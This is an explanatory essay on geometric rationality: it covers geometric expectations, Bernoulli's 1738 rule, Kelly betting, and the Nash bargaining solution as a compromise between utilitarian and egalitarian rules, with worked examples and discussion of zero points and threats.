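# Geometric rationality as an alternative to maximizing expected utility

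## What is a geometric expectation, and what does it mean to maximize one?

Geometric rationality is an approach to decisions under uncertainty in which an agent multiplies quantities that expected utility theory, the standard approach, would add. Most of its vocabulary comes from expected utility theory. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced the name in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. He used it for several existing techniques from economics, gambling and statistics that, he argued, share one piece of mathematics.

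### Expected utility and its axioms

A lottery, in decision theory, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss for ten dollars is a lottery, and so is a job application. An agent who has a number for each outcome can value a lottery by its arithmetic expectation: multiply each number by its probability and add up the results. If $f(x)$ is the number for outcome $x$ and $P(x)$ its probability, then

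$$E[f] = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the lottery with the highest $E[U]$, where $U$ is the agent's utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sorts the arguments for this into representation theorems and arguments about the long run. The representation theorem that matters most here is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which starts from preferences and derives the numbers. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function exists whose arithmetic expectation reproduces all of those preferences. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, a philosophical manuscript, lists the four conditions, known as the VNM axioms:

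- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

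Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. The axioms therefore leave the zero point and scale of a utility function open, as with the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Preferences alone can't settle whether an outcome has a utility of zero, or twice the utility of another. This makes no difference to an agent who averages utilities by adding them, but the zero point matters a great deal to one who multiplies them.

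### Averaging by multiplication

To get the geometric expectation of a quantity, raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

$$G[f] = \prod_x f(x)^{P(x)} = e^{E[\ln f]}.$$

The values must not be negative. With $n$ equally likely values, $G$ is the ordinary geometric mean, the $n$th root of their product. An improbable value gets a small exponent, so it has little effect on the result.

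Garrabrant's second post, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, has a convenient example. Someone with 100 dollars can bet any part of it, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Here are four possible stakes on heads, in dollars:

| Stake | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
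| 20 | 120 | 80 | 104 | 102.0 |
| 40 | 140 | 60 | 108 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

A bettor with 100 dollars can stake any part of it on an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time. Each extra dollar staked raises the arithmetic expectation by 20 cents, so an arithmetic maximizer bets the full 100 and goes broke 40 percent of the time. The geometric expectation of staking everything is $200^{0.6} \times 0^{0.4}$, which is zero. The geometric expectation peaks at a stake of 20, where it is $120^{0.6} \times 80^{0.4}$, or about 102. At a stake of 40, it is already below 100, the value of not betting.

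$G$ never exceeds $E$, and the two are equal when the outcome is certain. As Harwood points out, an arithmetic maximizer will therefore accept any gamble that a geometric maximizer prefers to a sure amount, but a geometric maximizer will often refuse gambles that an arithmetic maximizer accepts. The choice between the two averages matters mainly for gambles that risk a large share of the total. When the stakes are small compared with what the agents already have, they nearly agree. On a one-dollar bet in the example, $E$ is 100.20 and $G$ is about 100.195.

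To geometrically maximize something is to choose the option with the highest $G$. Textbooks usually describe this as maximizing an expected logarithm. The logarithm turns products into sums and powers into multiples, so $\ln G[f] = \sum_x P(x) \ln f(x) = E[\ln f]$. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the option with the larger $G$ also has the larger $E[\ln f]$. For the four stakes in the table, the expected logarithms are about 4.605, 4.625, 4.603 and minus infinity, which is the same order as their values of $G$.

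Garrabrant prefers the first description, partly because of the units. The geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, so one can compare it with a price, whereas an expected logarithm is in log dollars, which are hard to interpret. He also thinks the logarithm makes a simple operation look complicated, as if one defined multiplication as taking logarithms, adding them and exponentiating. On his account, people who were more used to adding than multiplying took the logarithm because doing so doesn't change which option is best, and this hid the fact that several fields were multiplying. These reasons concern clarity and don't change what anyone should choose. But the first description does avoid one confusion, since "maximize expected log wealth" sounds like a claim about how much people enjoy money.

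### Bernoulli's rule of 1738

The product form is much older than the name. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli set out a rule for valuing gambles in a Latin paper of 1738, available in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He was arguing against valuing a gamble by its arithmetic expectation in money. Suppose a very poor man holds a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He argued that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so $dy = b\,dx/x$, which makes utility $y$ a logarithm of wealth $x$. He then averaged these utilities arithmetically.

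Bernoulli then converted this result about expected logarithms into a rule about money alone, which he stated in words and in a formula. The rule is to add each possible gain to the existing fortune, raise each sum to the power of the number of ways it can occur, multiply the results together, take the root whose degree is the total number of cases, and subtract the original fortune. The amount before the subtraction is a geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. With probabilities in place of counts, it is the geometric expectation of final wealth.

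Bernoulli first applied it to two players who each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game. The geometric expectation of each player's wealth is then $\sqrt{50 \times 150}$, a little under 87 ducats, so playing is equivalent to losing more than 13. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the equivalent loss is only about six. Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain". He also considered a merchant who can pay 800 rubles to insure a cargo worth 10,000 on a sea route where five ships in a hundred are lost. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so an arithmetic maximizer would decline. By Bernoulli's rule, the merchant should insure unless he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

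Bernoulli's argument for the product differs from the modern one. He began with the hypothesis that the value of money is logarithmic, and the product followed from it. In its coin example, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* treats the value of money as linear and derives the product from bargaining between the possible future selves who will see heads or tails. Bernoulli also counted earning power as wealth, even a beggar's, so that only someone starving to death has a fortune of zero.

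### Is it only logarithmic utility?

For a single layer of averaging, maximizing a geometric expectation is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so the new name adds nothing. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves that an agent satisfies the VNM axioms exactly when some positive function $V$ both represents its preferences and has $G[V]$ as its value for every lottery. If an agent has utility function $U$, we can define $V = e^U$. Then $G[V] = e^{E[\ln V]} = e^{E[U]}$, which ranks lotteries just as $E[U]$ does. In the other direction, we can start from $V$ and define $U = \ln V$. The same proof works for the harmonic mean, and for any average found by applying an increasing function to the values, averaging arithmetically and then undoing the function.

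*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, disputes this conclusion. It argues that deciding how good each outcome is and deciding how to average when the outcome is uncertain are separate decisions. Alice and Bob might agree completely on how good each outcome is and still act differently because she averages arithmetically and he averages geometrically. The essay argues that it would be strange to tell Bob that his utility function is really the logarithm of the one he has just agreed to. Harwood makes the same case in nearly the same words, and adds the example of someone who decides that utility is logarithmic in wealth and then averages it geometrically. Calling her a maximizer of the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth presupposes that arithmetic averaging is more fundamental.

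The best reply, from a commenter on the essay, was that utility in the VNM sense is by definition the function whose arithmetic expectation an agent's behavior maximizes, so there is no separate choice about how to average. If someone programming a robot to act for you asked you to rate how good each outcome is, you would first want to know how the robot averages the ratings, because that determines which ratings produce the behavior you want. The author answered that "utility" in the essay meant goodness, which philosophers try to assess before considering risk.

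The critic seems right about behavior, at least while every value is positive: we couldn't tell from Bob's choices whether he averages geometrically or has a logarithmic utility function. The defense works only if goodness can be measured independently of choices among lotteries, on a scale with a meaningful zero. Moving the zero can change which choice is best. In the coin example, if the bettor has another 100 dollars in a bank account and counts it, the best stake rises from 20 dollars to 40, though the bet is the same. Money has a fairly natural zero, but another commenter doubted that welfare or strength of desire has one, since there may be no limit to how bad an outcome can be. The commenter concluded that geometric averaging suits wealth and arithmetic averaging suits welfare.

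### When an outcome is worth zero

The proof of equivalence needs $V$ to be positive. Suppose outcome L is worth 0, N is worth 1 and M is worth a million. Any mixture of L and M that gives L a positive probability has a geometric expectation of 0, which is below N, while M alone is worth a million. No mixture is exactly as good as N, so the agent violates continuity. In the logarithmic version, L has a utility of minus infinity, which a VNM utility function can't take. StrivingForLegibility allows minus infinity as an extension to cover betting and expects the results to still hold, but an agent with such an outcome no longer satisfies all four axioms.

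A second problem is that all lotteries with any chance of zero tie. Harwood imagines a population that will either double or go extinct. The geometric expectation is zero whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 99 percent. One can repair this by replacing zero with a tiny positive number, comparing the two lotteries by the ratio of their geometric expectations, and letting the tiny number shrink. The agent then picks the lottery with the lower chance of zero and considers the other outcomes only when those chances are equal. But the repaired rule is also extreme. The agent would accept a certain loss of 99.9 percent of the population to avoid a one in $10^{100000}$ chance of extinction, no matter how much the population would otherwise grow.

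*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* concedes that such an agent will accept options that leave it worse off with a probability arbitrarily close to one. A commenter objected that this still isn't strictly a money pump, which is a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The essay compares this behavior with the opposite fault of an expected-utility maximizer, which accepts an almost certain loss for a minute chance of something enormous, and finds neither better. The problem may be worse in practice than this comparison suggests, because many Bayesians refuse to give any event a probability of exactly zero. If one of those events has a utility of zero, then without the repair every real choice is a tie.

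### An arithmetic expectation inside the geometric one

The essay's author also told the critic that geometric averaging could describe an agent who prefers a lottery to each of its outcomes, which the independence axiom rules out. When the critic asked how, the author conceded that geometric averaging alone can't describe such an agent. A geometric expectation with an arithmetic one inside, written $G[E[U]]$, can, and StrivingForLegibility considers it the best available model of geometric rationality.

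Suppose two people have equal influence over a decision. Option A gives them utilities of 9 and 1, and option B gives them 1 and 9. The geometric expectation across the two people is $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$ for either option. If a fair coin decides between A and B, each person's expected utility is 5, and the geometric expectation of 5 and 5 is 5. The pair, taken as one agent, therefore prefers the coin to either option. No utility function over the options, logarithmic or otherwise, can reproduce this preference, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between the utilities of the options being mixed.

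An arithmetic expectation of arithmetic expectations reduces to a single one, as does a geometric expectation of geometric ones, which would have valued the coin at 3 like everything else. The mixed form doesn't reduce, so the order of operations matters. The complaint about renaming therefore holds for a lone bettor, who has no inner average to take, but fails for a group whose members each face uncertainty of their own.

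### The posts of 2022

Garrabrant loosely defined geometric rationality as techniques that "tend to maximize the geometric expectation" of natural features of the world or the self. The techniques he listed are Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, "arguably", Bayesian updating.

The series opens with Nash bargaining, in which several parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their utility gains over some zero point. Garrabrant presents it as a compromise between maximizing total utility and maximizing the utility of whoever is worst off. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* applies this bargaining within one person and arrives at Kelly betting, which means betting the share of one's wealth that maximizes the geometric expectation of that wealth. The same post connects this to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, by treating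 hypotheses as bettors who win money from one another. Only the third post defines $G$ and names the approach.

The November 24 post is about Thompson sampling, which means choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one. The next day's post is about belief. Someone who maximized the arithmetic expectation of the probability they assigned to the truth would put all of it on the most likely world, which nobody recommends. Next came a short post on respecting one's local preferences, and then the post in which Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. The December post, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, discusses a suggestion from earlier in the series that evolution inclined humans toward geometric rationality and that ideas popular on the forum have pulled its readers too far away from it. Garrabrant warned there that the case was "far from sound".

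## Why multiply people's utilities if you might be any of them?

Suppose you have to choose for a whole group before you know which member you are. The philosopher John Rawls called this position the veil of ignorance, and the economist John Harsanyi had used much the same idea before him. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, uses the veil to argue for multiplying people's utilities. Nobody has a good way to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Adding utilities or looking after the worst-off person requires such a scale, but multiplying doesn't.

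### What the two familiar rules need

A utilitarian treats the veil of ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of turning out to be person $i$, and $u_i$ that person's expected utility under some option. The utilitarian picks the option with the highest average, $\sum_i p_i u_i$. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, picks the option with the highest $\min_i u_i$, which makes the worst case as good as possible. If the group can use lotteries, the egalitarian will usually give everyone the same expected utility, because a lottery can usually help the person with the least at the expense of someone with more.

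The game theorist Ken Binmore points out in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) that Harsanyi and Rawls drew these opposite rules from the same thought experiment. Binmore sides with Harsanyi on the logic, because Rawls avoided the utilitarian conclusion only by rejecting standard decision theory. But he thinks Rawls had the sounder intuition about what the veil leads to under realistic conditions.

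Someone applying either rule has to choose some numbers first, since people's preferences don't determine the zero point or scale of their utilities. The utilitarian can ignore the zero points, because changing them shifts the average of every option equally, but still needs the probabilities and the scales. These two are easy to mistake for a single unknown, since the utilitarian multiplies them. The egalitarian needs both zero points and scales, but not probabilities. Garrabrant wrote "I got nothing" about the scales, but thought there was some hope of finding the probabilities and the zero points, which the next section discusses.

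He used two *Sesame Street* characters to show how much the scales matter. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian should spend almost everything on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best possible world gives him only a bazillionth of a unit. He is always the worst-off person, so an egalitarian should spend almost everything on him.

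A small example includes both monsters. Ann's utility $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and Ben's utility $b$ can then be at most $1 - a^2$. You are equally likely to be Ann or Ben. The table shows the utilities each of the two rules selects, in the original units, when we multiply Ann's utilities by various factors and leave Ben's unchanged.

| Factor for Ann | Utilitarian choice $(a, b)$ | Egalitarian choice $(a, b)$ |
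|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | (0.005, 1.000) | (0.995, 0.010) |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.750) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| 1.155 | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.577, 0.667) |
| 100 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.010, 1.000) |

Ann's preferences are the same in every row, but multiplying her utilities by 100 makes her the utilitarian's Cookie Monster, and multiplying them by 1/100 makes her the egalitarian's Oscar. The product $ab = a - a^3$ peaks at $a = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$ and $b = 2/3$ whatever the factor, because rescaling her utilities multiplies every option's product by the same number.

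### A scale on which both rules agree

In the row for 1.155, the two rules agree with each other and with the product. Garrabrant shows that, given the probabilities and zero points, some scaling of everyone's utilities always achieves this if lotteries are available and some option gives everyone positive utility. Under that scaling, the utilitarian and the egalitarian can both choose the option that maximizes $\prod_i u_i^{p_i}$. This product is a geometric expectation, over who you are, of each person's ordinary expected utility. With equal probabilities, maximizing it gives the Nash bargaining solution.

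The proof has four steps.

1. Start from any scales, and let X be the option with the highest average logarithm of utility, $\sum_i p_i \ln u_i$, which is also the option with the highest product. Everyone gets positive utility from X, because a single zero would make the product zero. The utilities at X are unique, since if two options with different utilities tied, a coin flip between them would have a higher product than either.
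2. Multiplying person $i$'s utility by a constant $c$ adds $p_i \ln c$ to the score of every option, so X stays on top. We can therefore divide each person's utility by what that person gets from X. Everyone now gets exactly 1.
3. On these scales, no option has a higher average than X. Suppose that option Y had an average of $1 + \varepsilon$. Consider a lottery that gives Y with a small probability $t$ and X otherwise. As $t$ rises from zero, average utility rises at the rate $\varepsilon$. Near 1, the logarithm of a number changes at the same rate as the number, so the average logarithm rises at the rate $\varepsilon$ too. But then the lottery has a higher product than X, which contradicts step 1.
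4. No option has a higher minimum than X either. An option that gave someone more than 1 and nobody less than 1 would have an average above 1, contrary to step 3.

For Ann and Ben, step 2 means multiplying $a$ by $\sqrt{3}$ and $b$ by 1.5. (The ratio of these factors is the 1.155 in the table.) The sum is then $\sqrt{3}\,a + 1.5(1 - a^2)$. Its slope, $\sqrt{3} - 3a$, is zero at $a = 0.577$, where the sum is largest, at 2. The lower of the two rescaled utilities is also highest at this point, because Ann's rises with $a$, Ben's falls, and both equal 1 here.

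### Is the shared choice unique?

The original post claimed that the agreement was almost unique. A commenter, Caspar Oesterheld, asked whether the proof ruled out other options on which the two rules could agree. It didn't, and Garrabrant corrected the post with a counterexample.

Suppose you are equally likely to be any of three people, whose utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ are limited only by $a \le 1$ and $b^2 + c^2 \le 1$. If we scale the first person's utility down far enough, they are the worst off under almost any division between the other two, so maximizing the minimum requires only $a = 1$. With scales of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the point $(1, 0.6, 0.8)$ has a minimum of 0.1 and a sum of 1.1, both the highest possible. Maximizing the minimum and maximizing the sum therefore both permit this point, and with other scales they would both permit $(1, 0.8, 0.6)$. The product is largest at $a =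 1$ and $b = c \approx 0.707$, whatever the scales.

The solution is unique again if we also require everyone to end up with the same rescaled utility, which Garrabrant considers arguably the true spirit of egalitarianism. Suppose that everyone gets 1 at some point and that no option has a higher average. For any option, the average of the logarithms of people's rescaled utilities is at most the logarithm of their average, and so at most $\ln 1 = 0$. The point where everyone gets 1 reaches 0, so it maximizes the product, and step 1 showed that the utilities at that maximum are unique. A tiered version of egalitarianism, which helps the next worst off once the lowest person can gain no more, would also remove the extra solutions in this example, but Garrabrant wasn't sure that it does so in general.

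### Nash's axioms

The usual argument for the product has no veil in it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal. He set each person's utility at zero for the case where they don't cooperate, and imposed three conditions on the outcome:

- Efficiency: the parties don't settle for an outcome if another is better for both.
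- Symmetry: if the set of available utility pairs looks the same with the parties swapped, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would settle on some outcome from a large set, they would also settle on it from any smaller set that contains it.

Later authors usually list a further condition, that rescaling a party's utility doesn't change the outcome. Nash built this into his account of utility. His independence condition concerns the removal of options and differs from the VNM independence axiom.

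Only the product meets all of these conditions. To prove this, Nash first rescaled the two utilities so that the point with the highest product became $(1, 1)$. No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of such a pair with $(1, 1)$ would have a product above 1. He next drew a square around all the available pairs, symmetric between the parties, with one side on the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would force the choice of $(1, 1)$. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, $(1, 1)$ is still the choice when only the original pairs are available. So the central move in Garrabrant's proof already appeared in Nash's 1950 proof, for two equal parties, though Nash didn't describe the line as utilitarian.

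Nash's example was a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if we treated their units as equal, Bill should keep it. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

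If we drop symmetry, the other conditions lead to a weighted product, $u_1^{h_1} u_2^{h_2} \cdots u_n^{h_n}$, in which the exponents stand for bargaining power. In *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2011), the economist Vladimir Matveenko credits this version to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972 and to Ehud Kalai in 1977. In the veil argument, the exponents are the probabilities of being each person. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's independence condition so that the outcome can respond to shifts in bargaining power. The resulting rules still rank outcomes by weighted products, but the weights can differ from one outcome to another.

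### Earlier versions of the coincidence

The agreement between the two rules is also older than Garrabrant's post. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), the game theorist Lloyd Shapley accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the individual utilities made it both equitable (the parties share the gains fairly) and efficient (it has the highest total). Matveenko reports that Yaari renamed these criteria "egalitarian" and "utilitarian" in 1981. Matveenko also proves the equivalence with Nash's solution for any number of people, including the version with unequal bargaining powers. In that version, a person's weight in the utilitarian sum is the egalitarian scale factor multiplied by bargaining power. Garrabrant's average has the same form, with $p_i$ in place of bargaining power. His main addition is to interpret those powers as probabilities behind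 the veil.

The argument may be circular, because we found the scales on which the rules agree by first maximizing the product. A different set of options would also have given different scales. A utilitarian who already has a view about how Ann's utility compares with Ben's has no reason to adopt these scales.

Matveenko asks whether a society could find the scales without knowing the answer in advance. Suppose it starts at some point on the frontier, sets exchange rates between people's utilities that make this point the utilitarian choice, moves to the point that is egalitarian at those rates, and repeats. For Ann and Ben, starting from the utilitarian 0.5, $a$ goes to 0.618, then 0.558, 0.587 and 0.572, approaching 0.577. On frontiers of the form $\delta x_1^{r} + (1-\delta) x_2^{r} = C$, the process converges when $r$ is between 1 and 2. But on a quarter circle, where $r = 2$, it alternates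 between the same two points forever.

*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (Rachmilevitch 2014) gives a better answer to the worry, at least for two people. It proves that, whatever scales we use for their utilities, the Nash point lies on the frontier between the utilitarian choice and the egalitarian one. On smooth frontiers, no other rule that ignores scale always lies between them, because we can rescale any such problem until the two choices coincide, and the rule must then choose that same point. So a utilitarian and an egalitarian who share a scale can be sure that maximizing the product is a compromise between them, even if nobody else knows what the scale is.

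Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reproduces Binmore's Meeting Game, which has a compromise of this kind. Adam and Eve must pick one of ten places to meet. The egalitarian place gives them gains of 24 each over not meeting, and the utilitarian place gives them 36 and 16. The Nash choice lies between these, at 30 and 20, with a product of 600 against 576 for either of the others. We can make the egalitarian and utilitarian rules agree by doubling Adam's gains and tripling Eve's, so that both get 60 at the Nash choice. Five other places also reach that total of 120, so a utilitarian would accept the Nash choice but have no reason to insist on it.

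With three people, maximizing the product may not be a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Rachmilevitch gives a counterexample in *The Nash bargaining solution: sometimes more utilitarian, sometimes more egalitarian* (2023). Suppose three people divide a pie, and the whole pie would be worth 10, 5 and 1 to them. The utilitarian rule gives all of it to the first person. The egalitarian rule gives each person a utility of about 0.77. Maximizing the product gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets a utility of 1.67, more than under either of the other rules.

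### Which way does the compromise lean?

Rachmilevitch has given two answers to this, both for two people. The earlier one, stated in the title of his 2014 paper, is that the Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian. One reason is that whenever the Nash point is egalitarian, it is also utilitarian (provided the utilitarian choice is unique), but it can be utilitarian without being egalitarian if the frontier has a kink. For instance, if the frontier has corners at $(0.75, 0.75)$ and $(1, 0.7)$, the second corner can have both the highest sum and the highest product, while the first is the egalitarian choice. Another reason is that, if each person's best possible utility is 1, the Nash point lies between the utilitarian choice and the choice that maximizes the average of the sum and the minimum.

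That is a fairly weak sense of "more utilitarian". In the example of Ann and Ben, the person who averages the two objectives makes the egalitarian choice, $a = 0.618$, so we learn nothing new from the theorem. The Nash value of 0.577 is also closer to 0.618 than to the utilitarian 0.5.

In the 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch shows that whether the Nash solution is closer to utilitarianism or egalitarianism depends on the problem. Suppose two people share a pie of size one. At the Nash division, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both, and the solution is closer to utilitarianism if this ratio is below one and closer to egalitarianism if it is above one. If a share $x$ is worth $x^{\alpha}$ to one person and $x^{\beta}$ to the other, with different exponents between 0 and 1, the solution is closer to utilitarianism when $\alpha + \beta < 1$. But this test depends on the unit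 for pie. If we count the same pie as 100 units, the ratio is a hundredth as large, and the test puts the solution closer to utilitarianism for every such pair of exponents. A test of this kind probably can't give an answer that is independent of the unit.

Unequal weights also favor the stronger party more in Rachmilevitch's argument than in the veil argument. Suppose one person has twice the other's weight in the utilitarian sum and is entitled to twice as much utility under the egalitarian rule. Rachmilevitch proves that the only scale-free compromise between the two rules has exponents in the ratio 4 to 1. In the veil argument, the probabilities enter only the average, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1.

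### Whose utilities, and whose veil?

Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Garrabrant's post, objected to its opening description of a utilitarian as someone who wants to satisfy everyone's goals. He argued that most utilitarians in philosophy care about welfare. If you kick a puppy and I never find out, you have thwarted one of my goals without making my life worse. He doubted that many utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99 percent of agents wanted them. Oesterheld replied that in social choice theory "utilitarianism" nearly always means the preference version, because preferences give utility functions a solid foundation and nothing comparable exists for welfare. Garrabrant agreed that the post was about preferences and should have carried a disclaimer.

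If welfare comes in units that we can compare between people, the scales are already fixed, and rescaling everyone to 1 discards information about who gains most. Rachmilevitch's *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012) describes this as a split within bargaining theory. The Nash solution treats utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond preference, while the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions require them to have some further meaning. The veil argument is therefore strongest for people who think that comparisons between persons are meaningless or hopeless. Garrabrant thinks one might want the Nash solution for fairness even if we could make such comparisons, but the post doesn't develop that separate argument.

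Others doubt that the veil is neutral. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that people behind it can't judge anything unless they can say whether they would rather be Adam in one situation or Eve in another. They need a rate of exchange between Adam's utility and Eve's to do that, and Binmore thinks they get it from their culture, so it reflects who holds power there. Multiplying utilities avoids the need for this rate. But Binmore also expects social evolution to shift the rates until the egalitarian outcome matches the Nash solution, which is what Adam and Eve would have got by bargaining with whatever power they had. If he is right, the fact that the product matches people's sense of fairness is weak evidence that the product is fair, because their sense of fairness has adapted to it.

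Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Garrabrant's post, went further and argued that humans are physical systems that don't come with utility functions, so anyone who assigns them one is building a model. The best model depends on the modeler's starting assumptions, and people can reach an impasse over what humans "really want". Someone who imagines being behind the veil still relies on those assumptions without noticing. An agent could even exploit this by adopting assumptions under which only it would endorse its own way of modeling, and so recognize itself behind the veil. Steiner's objection applies to any rule for combining people's utilities, including the utilitarian average. Multiplying makes the scale of each utility function irrelevant, but someone still has to decide what each person's preferences are and who counts as a person.

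## Where do the zero points and the weights come from?

Suppose Maya and Leo have to divide 100 dollars, and each of them values money linearly. If we count both people's gains from zero, the product of their gains is $x(100-x)$, where $x$ is Maya's share in dollars, and it peaks at an even split. Counting Maya's money in cents would multiply every product by 100, so the peak would stay at the same split. But suppose that Maya would get 20 dollars and Leo nothing if they failed to agree. If we count her gain from 20 dollars, the product is $(x-20)(100-x)$, which peaks when she gets 60.

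With zero points $d_M$ and $d_L$, and a weight of $p$ for Maya and $1-p$ for Leo, her share is

$$x = d_M + p\,(100 - d_M - d_L).$$

Each person gets their zero point, and they divide whatever remains in proportion to their weights.

| Maya's zero | Leo's zero | Maya's weight | Maya gets | Leo gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/2 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 60 | 40 |
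| 20 | 0 | 3/5 | 68 | 32 |
| 0 | −1,000 | 1/2 | 550 | −450 |

Either a higher zero point or a greater weight can produce the 60–40 split, so we can't tell from the split which one Maya had. If she gets both for the same reason, such as being in a stronger position, her advantage counts twice. Garrabrant admitted at the end of his series that he had no account of where the zero points come from.

### Vetoes and double losses

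The VNM axioms don't fix a zero point for utility, so preferences can't determine it. Setting a party's zero too high gives that party a veto, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. This is true even if the party's weight is small, since $0^{0.001}$ is still 0. *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* notes that a programmer might want this, and could assign zero to the states that a robot must avoid at all costs. A veto is less welcome in a group. If we set Oscar the Grouch's zero at the best world he could ever have, every option ties.

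Setting the zero very low has the opposite effect. If a party's zero is far below every option, at $-D$, then $\ln(u + D)$ is roughly $\ln D + u/D$. If every party's zero is this low, maximizing the product is nearly the same as maximizing a sum of utilities, each multiplied by $p/D$. Choosing $D$ then sets the scale of each party's utility, so choosing the zero points involves the same comparison between people that using the product was supposed to avoid.

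Utilities below zero cause a different problem. Utilities of −3 and −4 multiply to 12, more than the 10 from utilities of 2 and 5. Nash bargaining therefore excludes any option that leaves a party below its zero. This gives everyone a reason to take part, but then no benefit to others, however large, can justify pushing one party even slightly below zero. Garrabrant suggests setting the zero at something like an achievable default world, so that everyone can be at or above zero at once.

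### Threats

In an ordinary negotiation, the zero point is usually the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. But the parties may be able to change it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases where threats matter.

In the last row of the table, Maya has found a way to cost Leo 1,000 dollars at no cost to herself. Even if she never uses it, it lowers his disagreement point and moves 500 dollars from him to her. With equal weights, her share depends on $d_M - d_L$, so lowering Leo's disagreement point by a dollar helps her as much as raising her own by a dollar. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor reaches the same figure in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* and concludes that a rule like this rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other.

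Diffractor tentatively proposes requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium, so that neither party could do better by departing from its part of the plan if the talks failed. That rules out any threat that would cost Maya even a cent to carry out. It doesn't clearly rule out the threat that costs her nothing, because she would be indifferent about carrying it out. Diffractor concedes that there are usually many equilibria and no principled way to choose among them. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what the others would do if some walked away. One commenter objected that Maya could commit to the harsh policy in advance. The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when negotiations fail as the fallback, but noted that this remains unknown when they succeed.

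Economists have a well-developed account of what threats achieve. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave Nash's version a stronger justification and extended it to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is less of a problem. But showing that Maya could extract something from Leo doesn't show that she should have it, and Garrabrant wanted the product partly for fairness.

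### A default set by boundaries

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that a disagreement point means little unless something protects it from the negotiation. If a business deal simply fails, I would go home, but if you make an unacceptable threat during it, I might have you arrested. Critch proposes looking for the protection first. A boundary here is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Norms like "mind your own business" protect these layers, which gives each person a stable outcome to fall back on if negotiations fail.

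Critch would find the default by asking whether a physical boundary already exists, then whether a social convention protects it, and finally whether the parties would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect it. Garrabrant also mentions boundaries as a possible source of zero points. The idea works well for Maya's threat, which wouldn't count because injuring Leo would cross a boundary, but less well when the boundary itself is in dispute, as in most wars. A default in which each party goes home also favors whoever has the better home. Critch's last question looks circular too, because Garrabrant's argument from the veil can't start until we have the zero points.

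### Things that can't go below zero

Dollars are an example of what Garrabrant calls natural features. A count of coins has an obvious zero because it can't go negative. We still have to decide what to count, as the example of the bettor with a second bank account showed. Also, a gain in one natural feature is an improvement only if more of it is better.

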